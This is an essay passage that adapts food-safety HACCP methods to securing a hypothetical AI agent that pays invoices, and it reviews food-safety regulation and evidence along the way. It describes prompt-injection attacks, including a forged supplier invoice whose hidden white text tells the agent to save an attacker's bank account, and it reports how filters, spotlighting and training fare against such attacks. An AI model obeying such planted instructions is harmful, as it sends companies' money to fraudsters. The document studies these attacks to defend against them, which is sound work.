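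The assessment identifies "actionable process steps" instead of critical control points. An actionable process step is one with a significant vulnerability where protective measures are possible and essential. This definition is close to that of a critical control point but can select different steps. The FDA gives the example of a syrup tank. A HACCP team would probably worry about the ingredients and the heating, and see no need for a control while the syrup is in the tank. A food defense team might protect the tank first, because one person with access to it could poison everything made from the syrup.

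Companies still have to monitor their measures, correct failures and verify that staff follow the plan, but the rule has no equivalent of a critical limit. It is also more lenient about failures, since it does not require a company to evaluate all the affected food after every lapse. Undercooked food may well be dangerous, but food in a tank left unlocked for an hour is probably still safe. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company must review its whole plan at least every three years, and review the relevant parts when it learns of a new vulnerability.

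The FDA estimated that the rule would cost food producers between $280 million and $490 million a year, but it had too little data on such attacks to put a value on the benefits. Instead, it calculated that the rule would pay for itself by preventing 28 to 48 attacks a year like those that had already happened in the United States, or by preventing, once every 270 to 470 years, a terrorist attack that killed thousands. This calculation doesn't measure whether the rule has prevented any attacks, so the case for food defense depends mainly on the reasoning behind it.

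Britain has similar methods named after HACCP. Threat Assessment and Critical Control Points (TACCP) covers malicious attacks such as tampering, while Vulnerability Assessment and Critical Control Points (VACCP) focuses on food fraud, as the malting industry's trade association, MAGB (2020), explains. The British national standards body, BSI, publishes the current TACCP guide, *PAS 96:2026* (2026), which is voluntary. The guide assumes that a company already has a system such as HACCP and adds food defense to it.

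### Using both methods on the invoice agent

The company with the invoice agent could combine the methods in the same way. Some of its hazards involve no attacker, such as a misread German number or a payment tool that reports an error after sending the money. These hazards do not adapt to the company's checks, so HACCP applies to them almost unchanged. If tests on a good sample of invoices show that the software reads amounts correctly, the company can rely on that result until its software or its suppliers' formats change.

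For attacks, the company should assume that a malicious email has already got past every filter and that the model will obey it, much as the FDA assumes that a contaminant survives processing. The company would then ask what the agent could do next. The closest equivalent to the inside attacker is probably a forger who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The forger's email would come from the right address and could mention real orders.

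This changes the priorities in the hazard list. Past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do, since he can choose the most rewarding target. The list rated false bank details in a supplier's record as unlikely until one forgery succeeds, but a forged record puts every payment to that supplier at risk until somebody notices, whereas a forged invoice affects only one. The company should therefore restrict who and what can change the record, even if nobody has attacked it yet.

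HACCP's flow diagram, monitoring, corrective actions and records are still useful against an attacker. Attacks on food are rare, but anyone can email an invoice at almost no cost, so the company should be stricter than the food defense rule when a control fails. If the approval rule for accounts stops working for an hour, the company should check every payment made in that time. It should also review its plan far more often than every three years. The tests on Gemini 4 Argon suggest that it should repeat any test of a filter or model whenever attackers gain access to a much stronger AI model.

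## What makes a control point critical

The hazard analysis left ten hazards on the invoice agent's list, and the company could act on most of them at several steps. For example, it could counter a hidden instruction by filtering the attachment at S2, using a more resistant model at S5, or restricting the payment tool at S6. A small company can't watch all these steps closely. HACCP's second principle, determining the critical control points, helps it choose the few that need constant attention.

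### Control points, prerequisites and preventive controls

NACMCF defines a control point as any step at which someone can control a biological, chemical or physical factor. A critical control point (CCP) is a step where control is possible and is essential to prevent or eliminate a safety hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. A plant that makes beef patties can control the amount of pepper at the mixer, but too much pepper isn't a safety hazard. Keeping the raw meat cold does affect safety, but if an oven later kills the bacteria, the cold room is probably not critical for that hazard.

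Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) compares CCPs with prerequisite programs, which apply to the plant as a whole. Good hygiene usually makes many hazards less likely without targeting any one of them, whereas a CCP controls a particular hazard at a particular step. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If cleaners miss a wall, the plant has to clean it but can usually still sell the food. If an oven misses its limit, the plant must keep the affected food from customers and decide what to do with it. Some practices fall in between, such as cleaning a mincer, which needs more attention if people will eat the meat raw or lightly cooked.

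The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became US law in 2011, uses the broader term "preventive control" for a measure that a plant needs in order to control a hazard it has identified. The term includes CCPs, cleaning, supplier checks and the separation of allergens. A preventive control doesn't need a critical limit, so the term suits measures that no single number can capture. However, CCP is the more useful term for someone with few staff and a long list of possible controls for an agent, because it gives more help in deciding what to watch first.

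### The decision tree

Many teams choose their CCPs with a decision tree, a short series of questions that they answer for each hazard at each step. NACMCF calls it "merely a tool" and warns that it does not replace expert knowledge. The traditional version has four questions:

1. Is there a control measure for the hazard at this step? If there is none and safety requires one here, the team has to change the step, the process or the product. If safety does not require one, the step is not a CCP.
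2. Does this step eliminate the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, it is a CCP.
3. If not, could contamination be above the acceptable level, or rise above it? If it could not, the step is not a CCP.
4. Will a later step eliminate the hazard or reduce it enough? If so, this step is not a CCP. If not, it is.

The table applies these questions to dangerous *E. coli* at two beef plants. One cooks its patties before selling them, and the other sells its ground beef raw.

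| Question | Grinding, before cooking | Cooking | Grinding, for sale raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control measure here? | Yes, cold slows growth | Yes, heat | Yes, cold slows growth |
| 2. Enough to deal with the hazard? | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Could contamination be unacceptable? | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| 4. Will a later step deal with it? | Yes, the oven | Not needed | No later step in the plant |
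| Result | Not a CCP | CCP | CCP |

The plant can't count on customers to make the raw beef safe, though they will presumably cook it. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) explains why in *Industry Guideline for Minimizing the Risk of Shiga Toxin-Producing Escherichia coli (STEC)* (2021). Cattle carry these bacteria in their gut and on their hides, and slaughter can spread them to the surface of the meat. They stay on the surface of a steak, where ordinary cooking kills them even if the middle is rare. Grinding moves them to the inside, where they may survive in a rare burger. FSIS therefore treats these strains as an adulterant in raw ground beef but not in whole steaks and roasts.

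The invoice agent does something similar at S2, where the extraction software mixes hidden white text into the text that the model reads.

The last column of the table also shows that a team could follow the traditional tree correctly and still end up with a CCP whose control is inadequate. Grinding becomes a CCP because no later step kills the bacteria, but keeping the meat cold does not kill them either. FSIS points out that freezing stops the bacteria from multiplying but does not remove those already there.

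In 2022 Codex Alimentarius added a decision tree that avoids this. The team first asks whether prerequisite programs can control the hazard at this step, and then whether a specific control measure exists there. Next it asks whether a later step will deal with the hazard, in which case the later step should be the CCP. If not, it asks whether the present step can reduce the hazard to an acceptable level. If it can't, the team has to change the step, the process or the product. Codex advises that if controls at two steps work together against the same hazard, both steps should be CCPs. A company that relied on a filter and a resistant model together would therefore have to monitor both.

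FSIS's *HACCP Model for Raw Non-Intact Beef* (2021) shows how a hypothetical plant might change its process. Some of the plant's beef comes from suppliers who expect it to be sold as whole cuts, so nobody has treated or tested it for grinding. The plant therefore treats this beef with organic acid before grinding it, and the treatment is a CCP. The other CCP is the meat's temperature at packaging, which is controlled to limit bacterial growth.

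The plant also buys beef with a certificate for each lot showing that tests did not find the dangerous strains. The model plan has no CCP for the presence of *E. coli* in this beef because it rates contamination as not reasonably likely, based on the certificates, the suppliers' letters of guarantee and the plant's own testing program. But if a plant rates a hazard as not reasonably likely because a prerequisite program prevents it, FSIS treats that program as part of the HACCP system and requires the plant to validate it.

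The same condition should apply to the invoice agent. The company left malicious tool descriptions off the hazard list because it wrote all the agent's tools itself. That decision relies on a policy of using only in-house tools, so the company would need evidence that the policy works, such as a check that nobody has connected an outside tool.

### Elimination or reduction

Because a CCP only has to reduce a hazard "to an acceptable level", a plant can call its acid treatment a CCP even if some bacteria survive. Dean Cliver, an emeritus professor of food safety at the University of California, Davis, thought this had ruined the method. In *HACCP Is Dead*, an opinion column for the Institute of Food Technologists, he recalled that the space program excluded foods without adequate CCPs. Regulators later required parts of the industry to write a plan for every product and find a CCP for every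 hazard. According to Cliver, this sometimes meant redefining a CCP as a measure that merely reduced the hazard. He said everyone was usually satisfied with this until the next outbreak or recall.

Cliver's models for a critical control point were kill steps, which destroy a pathogen instead of making it rarer. Pasteurizing milk and sterilizing canned food in retorts are two examples. He wanted plants to seal raw ground beef in its final package and then irradiate it, so that nothing could contaminate it again before it reached the kitchen. He blamed the lack of irradiated beef in shops on activists who frightened the public, on timid companies and agencies, and on Congress, which had complicated the safety tests by classing irradiation as a food additive.

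The line between elimination and reduction is less sharp than Cliver suggested, though he had a point. Cooking is also a reduction, though a very large one. NACMCF gives a 100,000-fold reduction in salmonella as an example of a goal for cooking. If every patty started with 1,000 bacteria, that would leave about one survivor per 100 patties, while a treatment that killed 90 percent would leave 100 bacteria in each patty. A plan that calls both treatments CCPs without giving the size of each reduction hides this difference.

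Food Safety Magazine's *Beyond HACCP* (2002) makes a milder version of this complaint. Control at one CCP may eliminate a hazard, while control at another may only delay the growth of bacteria, and most decision trees do not record which kind of control the team has chosen. A plan could fix this by stating, next to each CCP, what the control does to the hazard and how much of the hazard may remain. An agent's plan could state the same things about a filter.

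William Sperber, Pillsbury's early hazard analyst, argued in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (2005) that much of the food supply chain has no definitive CCP, a point he repeated with Stier four years later. Food companies can still take safety measures there, but most of these will be prerequisite programs. He therefore wanted people to say "Farm to Table Food Safety" instead of "farm-to-table HACCP".

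NACMCF's 1997 guidelines contain an answer to both Sperber and Cliver, although they predate Sperber's article and were not written in reply to Cliver. The committee's definition of a CCP includes reducing a hazard to an acceptable level alongside preventing or eliminating it. The committee reasons that people cannot prevent every hazard but can control virtually all of them, and it insists that a HACCP plan needs a solid foundation of prerequisite programs. These points are a good answer to the charge that a control must eliminate a hazard to be worth having. They do not refute Cliver's history, since the committee was writing more than three decades after the space program began, and they leave open who decides what level is acceptable.

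Sperber's criticism is harder to answer because the committee's definition cannot create a control where none exists. Under the current Codex Alimentarius, a business may apply the method and find that it needs no CCPs, though it should review that conclusion periodically.

Petfood Industry's *HACCP* (2015), an opinion piece, goes further and asserts that a CCP could very rarely have prevented the recent major incidents at HACCP-certified plants. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that CCPs are unimportant. If ovens and retorts reliably kill bacteria, most of the remaining incidents will have other causes, such as poor cleaning.

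If an agent has no reliable control against a hazard, Cliver would probably advise finding one or keeping the agent away from the task, as the space program excluded certain foods. Sperber would probably advise using the best general precautions available without calling them a HACCP plan. Cliver's approach seems better for a payment that nobody can recover, while Sperber's may be good enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check.

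### Prerequisite programs for agents

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, describes practices in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that would count as prerequisite programs in HACCP. These practices make many attacks less damaging, regardless of what the attacker has written.

The most basic control is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that processes invoices needs to read a supplier's record, but it may not need to change it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little harm in a tightly restricted agent could lead to stolen data in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

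Isolated execution, or sandboxing, can confine a single program as well as a whole agent. If the company ran the extraction software at S2 without access to the internet or the payment system, an attachment that exploited a bug in that software could not send out data or payments.

Credentials, such as the keys that let an agent use a payment system, should expire quickly. Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant permissions for one task and revoke them immediately afterward, but lists this among its open questions because it could make recurring tasks awkward. The invoice agent repeats its task all day, so a person could hardly grant each permission by hand, but ordinary software could issue a credential for each invoice and cancel it when the run ends. Quick expiry would also make a stolen credential less useful in a case like Cline's, where someone used one to publish altered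 software.

Companies can also vet the makers of the tools they use. Some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and a company can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. However, Li and colleagues showed that a tool's description can change after installation, so one check is not enough. Under the FSIS model plan, a beef supplier provides a letter of guarantee every year and a certificate with every lot. Similarly, a company could review a tool's maker once a year and check each new version before the agent uses it.

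None of this stops an attack that needs only the permissions the agent must have. An agent that pays invoices must be able to trigger payments, and a fraud using a forged invoice needs only that ability. The answer to the first question in the newer Codex decision tree, whether prerequisite programs are enough, would therefore be no.

Calling a control a "prerequisite" can also be a way to avoid monitoring it. Food Safety Magazine describes plants that classified many critical operations as prerequisites, leaving an automatic metal detector as the only CCP. This reduced the monitoring they had to do and the records inspectors would see. An agent's operator could do something similar by calling every difficult control "general security" and monitoring only what the software already measures.

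### Singapore's ranking of controls

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, matches risks to controls according to what an agent can do, such as search the web or make payments. Singapore's national guidance on agents refers to this framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

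*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a method for choosing which of an agent's risks to control. A company lists its agent's capabilities, looks up the risks associated with them, and scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It keeps the risks that reach its chosen thresholds and applies the controls listed for them. For a hypothetical research agent, this reduced 38 risks to 10, with 17 controls in total.

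Each control has a level. Level 0 controls are fundamental requirements. A company should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them meaningfully, and Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems. These levels do not follow the decision tree's question, although Khoo and colleagues describe them as based on "criticality".

Level 0 includes filters that look for prompt injection, and delimiters that mark untrusted text, used with an instruction to treat that text as data. If either of these failed, a later control could still prevent the harm. Level 1 includes a rule that the agent may only propose a transaction, which a separate controller then carries out. If that controller approves a payment to a forger, there may be no later step to stop it. A HACCP team would therefore be more likely to call the controller critical, although the framework ranks it lower.

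The draft list is not entirely consistent either. It puts human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" at Level 0, but human approval of "high-impact actions" at Level 1. It also puts limiting access tokens to the minimum scope at Level 0, but limiting an agent's permissions to the minimum at Level 1.

Some of this difference reflects the framework's purpose, which is to give a large organization a common baseline for many kinds of agents. A control's fixed level cannot account for what comes after it in a particular agent. A filter that takes few resources to run can be a sensible requirement for every agent even if it is not critical in any of them. A company whose agent makes payments would probably still find the transaction controller on its list, since Level 1 controls are not merely optional. Khoo and colleagues also ask companies to assess the risk that remains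 after the controls are in place. They have not yet tested empirically how well the framework works.

The framework is therefore a reasonable source of prerequisite programs and possible controls for the invoice agent. The company still has to look at the order of the steps to find which controls are critical.

### If this step fails

For each hazard and each possible control, the company can ask whether a later step would stop the harm if this one failed. If so, the later step is the better candidate for a CCP. Otherwise, this step is critical, and the company must also show that the control there is good enough or change the process.

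Whether a control point is critical depends on the hazard. A rule about which accounts can receive money may stop payment of a forged invoice, but it won't stop an email that reveals another supplier's prices. The company therefore has to assess each control point separately for every hazard on its list.

The company must also be able to rely on the later step. Food Safety Magazine criticizes food companies that avoided CCPs by pointing to later operations outside their control, sometimes without warning the people who would receive the food. An agent's operator would make the same mistake by assuming the bank will notice a suspicious transfer. A second language model that reads the same attachment may also be unreliable, because the text that fooled the first model may fool the second.

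Finally, "after" has to include later runs of the agent. Every payment check may work on the day the agent saves a false bank account for a supplier, so the company has to follow that supplier's record from S6 back to S3 before deciding that a later step will catch the error.

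## Where control points reduced illness, and what the evidence cannot show

US law has required parts of the food industry to use HACCP since the 1990s. There is some evidence on whether this has made people healthier, but it is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. Regulators usually imposed HACCP on a whole industry along with other new rules, which left researchers without a comparison group of plants that differed only in not using HACCP.

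### Juice and pasteurization

The best evidence comes from fruit juice. In the 1990s people fell ill, and some died, after drinking juice that had not been pasteurized or otherwise treated. In response, the FDA (1998) proposed that juice makers use HACCP. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated the rule's effect from US records of foodborne illness for 1998 to 2008. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in illnesses from juice with the change in illnesses from other foods over the same period. This helps separate the rule's effect from general causes, such as a change in reporting. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favorably with its cost.

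The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, so anything else that affected only juice could be mistaken for an effect of HACCP. Warning labels are an obvious candidate. According to Buzby and Crutchfield, economists at the Department of Agriculture, the FDA proposed a second rule at the same time, requiring warning labels on untreated juice. That rule became final in July 1998, near the start of Minor and Parrett's data. The labels may have put off some customers or persuaded some producers to start pasteurizing. If those changes took a few years, their effect would be hard to distinguish from that of HACCP.

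The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* makes a more basic objection to the FDA's HACCP rule for juice: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." By its account, the FDA official in charge wanted the rule to cover even a neighborhood girl's lemonade stand. He lost that argument, but the rule still covered every kind of juice when only apple and orange juice were causing problems. The FDA expected the rule to cost $44 million to $58 million in the first year and $23 million a year after that.

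Defenders of HACCP usually reply that it led producers to pasteurize. Heat was already known to kill bacteria, yet some companies were selling untreated juice. The rule made them analyze the hazard and cut the most dangerous bacteria 100,000-fold, which is hard to do without a step that kills them. That is a fair reply, but a short law requiring all juice makers to pasteurize might have prevented just as many illnesses with less paperwork. Minor and Parrett could not test that, because no group of producers had to pasteurize without also writing a HACCP plan.

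### Salmonella on chicken

The 1996 rule for meat and poultry affected far more food, and its results are harder to interpret. It included HACCP plans, written sanitation procedures, tests for salmonella and *E. coli*, and new enforcement, according to a report from the USDA Economic Research Service. For each product, FSIS limited the share of samples that could contain salmonella, based on how common salmonella had been in national surveys before the rule.

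Plants adopted the system in stages, starting with the large ones in January 1998. *Testing for Salmonella in raw meat and poultry products* (Rose, Hill and colleagues, 2002) reports on the 98,204 samples that inspectors collected in the first three years. More than 80 percent of the sample sets met the standards. The table compares these standards with the results for 2000, from the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation*.

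| Product | Standard (percent of samples positive) | Result in 2000 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Market hogs | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 |

From 1998 to 2000, 10.2 percent of broilers tested positive for salmonella, about half the earlier level. Rose and colleagues worked for FSIS and had reason to credit the rule, but wrote only that the declines "may partly reflect" improvements in the industry. FSIS also cautioned that it had designed the tests to track individual plants, and that they were a poor basis for estimating how common salmonella was nationwide.

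Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, two other FSIS researchers, studied how cleaner chicken affected public health. According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, they found that the share of contaminated broilers fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000, and estimated that chicken caused about 190,000 fewer cases of salmonella poisoning in 2000 than in 1995. The estimate of cases comes from a model that combined surveys of slaughter plants with public health data, not from a direct count, so it depends on how the model linked contaminated carcasses to illness. Contamination fell by another 13 percent from 2000 to 2007, but the estimated effect on illness was not statistically significant.

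In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) used hospital records and found 27,790 stays involving salmonella among Americans aged 65 and over from 1991 to 2004. They treated HACCP as starting everywhere in the first week of 1997. The rate of hospital stays was already falling by about 5 percent a year before then and kept falling at the same pace afterwards. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast but stopped in Kentucky, Tennessee, Mississippi and Alabama. They had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that hospital stays would have risen without HACCP. Using a single start date for the whole country would also have blurred any effect.

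The two results may be compatible. Chui and colleagues put salmonella infections in the United States at about 1.4 million a year, so 190,000 fewer cases would be a fall of about 14 percent. Spread over the eight years from 1997 to 2004, the fall is less than 2 percent a year, which would be easy to miss in hospital records.

The long-run evidence is also mixed. In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) summarized more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took in plants between 2000 and 2018 and compared them with roughly 100,000 samples from shops. Salmonella became less common overall, but the trend varied by product and period. They concluded that the causes could not be identified from the data.

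Cleaner meat has not clearly led to less illness. Pew Charitable Trusts' *12 Charts Explore America's Salmonella Problem* (2021) put the rate of illness from salmonella in food at almost the same level as in 2000. WATTAgNet, a poultry industry publication, noted no obvious change in human cases since before HACCP began. According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, FSIS answered this kind of criticism by saying that a rise in illness from one food can hide a fall in illness from another.

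Williams and Ebel (2022) found in *Temporal changes in the proportion of Salmonella outbreaks* that between 1998 and 2017 the share of Salmonella outbreaks from eggs fell from 33 to 6 percent, while the share from pork rose from 4 to 18 percent. Outbreaks from chicken stayed at about eight or nine a year, but Americans were eating 15 percent more chicken per person by the end, so each serving had probably become safer. Williams and Ebel estimated that the risk per serving fell by between 15 and 35 percent for beef, chicken and turkey. Their estimate assumes that a food's share of outbreaks matches its share of all illnesses, and they warned against drawing conclusions about causes.

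### HACCP or the salmonella standards

Even the large improvement in the late 1990s may owe as much to the salmonella standards as to HACCP. Under the 1996 rule, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors from a plant that failed its standard three times, which shuts down production, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin. A company challenged this in court and won, and an appeals court upheld the decision. According to Food Poisoning Bulletin, this took away the agency's only means of enforcement. FSIS continued to test poultry and publish the results, but a plant could now fail and keep selling.

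Progress may have slowed after 2000 because the easiest improvements usually come first, rather than because of that ruling. Williams and Ebel thought it had slowed because HACCP was no longer new, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012).

FSIS then introduced a simpler rating for plants in 2006 and publicly named mediocre and poor performers from 2008 to 2010 (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017, *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella*). In 2011 it cut the Salmonella limit for broilers from 20 to 7.5 percent. Results from before and after 2006 are difficult to compare because the agency also changed its sampling that year.

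In 2016 FSIS added Salmonella standards for chicken parts, such as legs and wings. The agency chose them on the assumption that they would reduce the share of contaminated samples by 30 percent (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing the effectiveness of performance standards for Salmonella contamination of chicken parts*). HACCP plans had been compulsory for more than 15 years by then, so FSIS evidently expected the standards to achieve something the plans had not.

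A company that runs an AI agent can measure each control's effect separately more easily than food safety researchers can. It can send the same forged invoices through a test copy of the agent with a different control switched on each time. The equivalent food test would be unethical because it would mean serving people contaminated chicken. The agent results would hold only for the forgeries tested, but the company would know which control had stopped them.

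### Foods with and without a kill step

If Cliver was right that a critical control point should destroy the hazard, foods with a kill step should have improved more than raw foods. The evidence only partly supports this. *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* (Bazaco, Batz and colleagues, 2026) compares average yearly outbreaks in 2014–2018 with those in 1998–2003, and is the source of the figures below for *Listeria*, eggs and beef.

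| Food and hazard | Kill step before sale? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, various bacteria | Yes, usually pasteurization | About 460 to 510 fewer illnesses a year |
| Meat and poultry (mainly ready-to-eat), *Listeria* | Yes, usually cooking | 1.4 fewer outbreaks a year |
| Dairy (mainly cheese and ice cream), *Listeria* | Often, pasteurization | 1.7 more outbreaks a year |
| Eggs, salmonella | Usually none | 10.1 fewer outbreaks a year |
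| Meat (mostly beef), *E. coli* O157 | None if sold raw | 5.3 fewer outbreaks a year |
| Chicken, salmonella | None if sold raw | No clear change in outbreaks |

Juice and ready-to-eat meat fit one half of Cliver's view, and chicken fits the other. Cheese and ice cream do not fit, probably because a kill step protects food only until something contaminates it again. *Listeria*, for example, can grow in a refrigerator and spread on slicers and countertops. In 2024 investigators linked a large outbreak to liverwurst, which is cooked.

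Beef became safer without a kill step. In 1994 FSIS declared *E. coli* O157 an adulterant in raw ground beef, which made it illegal to sell ground beef that contained it, and began testing for it. Bazaco and colleagues attribute the improvement to this policy and the industry's response. Some of them work for FSIS, but the improvement is large and lasted through the final period they studied.

The evidence that regulation reduced illness from eggs is weaker. *A retrospective review of the economic impact* (Minor and Parrett, 2016) used the difference-in-differences design again and found that an FDA rule on egg production prevented between 308 and 434 illnesses a year. But the data ended in 2008, and producers did not have to comply until 2010 at the earliest. Bazaco and colleagues suggest that the industry began to prepare after the FDA proposed the rule in 2004. This is plausible, but Williams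 and Ebel's figures show that the share of outbreaks from eggs had been falling since 1998. The estimate may therefore include a decline that was already under way, and the juice result calls for some caution for the same reason.

Bazaco and colleagues found about 318 more illnesses a year in salmonella outbreaks linked to raw meat and poultry in 2014–2018 than in 1998–2003, although the number of outbreaks did not rise. Genetic sequencing had improved by then, so investigators may simply have connected more patients to each outbreak.

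Sweden tackled salmonella in chicken earlier in the supply chain. Producers there have heated poultry feed since 1972, according to *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*. They began HACCP-based checks on feed voluntarily in 1984, and the checks became compulsory in 1991. The number of infected flocks barely changed for four years after 1984 and then fell considerably. However, in 1984 the government also began requiring tests of flocks before slaughter and stopped compensating farmers for destroying infected ones. Any of these measures could have contributed, but Sweden's experience suggests that a raw product can benefit from a kill step applied to one of its ingredients.

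### Salmonella policy since 2024

Salmonella still infects an estimated 1.28 million Americans a year and kills 238, according to Farm Forward (2025), a group that campaigns against factory farming. The group attributes about a quarter of the infections to chicken and turkey. *25-Year Analysis Shows U.S. Chicken Consumption is Up, Salmonella Outbreaks Hold Steady* (Henderson, 2025) describes a study by government researchers that matches the earlier finding on chicken.

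In August 2024 FSIS (2024) proposed treating raw poultry more like ground beef by barring producers from selling chicken or ground turkey that contained certain types of salmonella above set levels. According to PolicyRisk's *USDA Hosts Salmonella Showdown for Poultry Producers* (2025), the agency received more than 7,000 comments, some questioning its legal authority, and withdrew the proposal on April 25, 2025.

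Its replacement so far is voluntary. In June 2026 FSIS announced a pilot project for raw poultry plants, described in its *Constituent Update* (2026). Plants can either measure salmonella at many points in the process, which the industry calls biomapping, or add at least one validated critical control point for salmonella to their HACCP plans. They may also ask to test carcasses less often, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026).

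The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler complained of the pilot in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, "This one measures. It does not decide." He has a point, since better measurements do not keep contaminated chicken off the market, but they could show which steps reduce salmonella. FSIS still has to invite plants to validate a control point for salmonella thirty years after issuing the HACCP rule.

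### Drinking water

The largest use of similar methods outside food is in drinking water. The World Health Organization has recommended "water safety plans" since 2004, and at least 93 countries have used them. A water supplier forms a team, looks for risks at every stage from the source to the tap, checks its existing controls, fixes the gaps, and monitors the result.

Iceland started earlier. *Chemical quality and regulatory compliance of drinking water in Iceland* (2016) explains that the country classified drinking water as food in 1995, which created a legal duty to prevent contamination systematically. *Icelandic experience with water safety plans* reports that larger suppliers adapted HACCP and smaller ones used a simpler five-step version.

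Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and colleagues (2012), in *Benefits of Water Safety Plans*, examined more than a decade of Icelandic data. After suppliers introduced the plans, fewer water samples had high bacteria counts and fewer failed to meet legal requirements. People in areas with a plan were 14 percent less likely to see a doctor with diarrhea. This is some of the best evidence that a method like HACCP can improve health. However, Iceland is a rich country with clean groundwater, and other changes during that period could have contributed.

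The evidence from poorer countries is weaker. *Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Kumpel, Delaire and colleagues, 2018) studied 99 water systems in 12 countries before and after they adopted plans. At 82 of them, staff said the plan had led to better infrastructure, such as new pumps or automatic chlorination. Staff also held more meetings about water safety and tested the water more. But the study had no comparison group, and at about two-thirds of the sites the researchers collected the "before" data after the plan had started. They could not use the health data, partly because the hospitals and the water systems served different areas.

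Donors other than the program's main sponsor gave money linked to the plans at 37 sites. A plan might therefore help mainly by showing donors what to pay for, which would not show that the control points themselves worked. Kumpel and colleagues also found that systems with higher audit scores generally did not have better results. A trial listed on the registry site Syfrah could provide stronger evidence because it compares water systems that adopt a plan with others that do not.

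### Conditions that the successes share

Juice, ground beef and Icelandic water improved under different rules, but in each case the rules required a specific result that someone could check. Juice makers had to cut dangerous bacteria by a stated amount, beef plants faced government tests for one strain of *E. coli*, and Icelandic suppliers had to meet legal requirements for the water itself. Failure also had consequences, most clearly for beef, which a company could not sell if it tested positive.

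The rules for raw chicken met these conditions only for a time. The salmonella standard gave plants a definite target, but after the court ruling they could miss it and stay open. Plants kept their HACCP plans throughout, and the number of outbreaks did not fall. Eggs are a partial exception, because outbreaks linked to them declined for years before producers had to comply with any new requirements.

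If the same conditions matter for agents, the company with the invoice agent should judge its plan more by how much money goes to the wrong account than by how many emails its filter blocks. It could check for misdirected payments by asking a sample of suppliers each month whether they received what the agent recorded as paid. Someone would also need the authority to stop the agent's payments if the suppliers' answers did not match its records.

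## Controls that detect injected instructions and controls that limit their effect

The company with the invoice agent wants a verifiable result: money goes only to the supplier's account. Some controls make the model less likely to obey planted text, while others limit what the agent can do if the model obeys anyway. Khoo and colleagues similarly distinguish controls that make a failure less likely from those that reduce its impact.

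The white-text forgery will show how the controls differ. This time the forger poses as Harlow Paper, a real supplier, and requests $4,800. The forger's account number is in plain view, and the line of white text instructs the agent to save that number in Harlow's record before paying.

### Filters, markers and training

An input filter is usually a small model trained on examples of injections and of ordinary text. It scores each incoming text, and software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The invoice agent's filter belongs after S2, so that it also receives the white text. Some filters delete the suspicious sentences and pass on the rest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, which also receives the user's request so that it can keep whatever the task needs.

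In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and plants attacks in what the agent reads. The filter flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions, or 35 percent. It flagged none of 108 attacks that used false data instead, such as text in an email that the model mistook for the name of a different sender. Such a filter might flag the white line on the forged invoice, but nothing about the account number would trigger it, because the number looks like any other.

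Filters can also block legitimate work, and an accounts department would probably soon switch off a filter that did so often. When Ma and colleagues ran PIGuard on simulated everyday tasks with no attack under way, the share of tasks completed fell from 40 to 5 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 60 to 5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Developers can also use a technique called spotlighting, in which they put markers around untrusted text or encode it so that the model can tell it apart, and instruct the model to treat it as data. A simpler variant repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These measures add little overhead, but they work poorly. On simulated shopping tasks, Ma and colleagues found that spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini only from 28.9 to 27.8 percent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 36.7 to 46.1 percent.

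Training has achieved much more. Developers show the model many examples in which a document contains an instruction, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with no other defense, only about two of the 935 planted instructions worked (0.2 percent). A year earlier, Costa, Köpf and colleagues had counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The two tests differed in some details, but the improvement is large.

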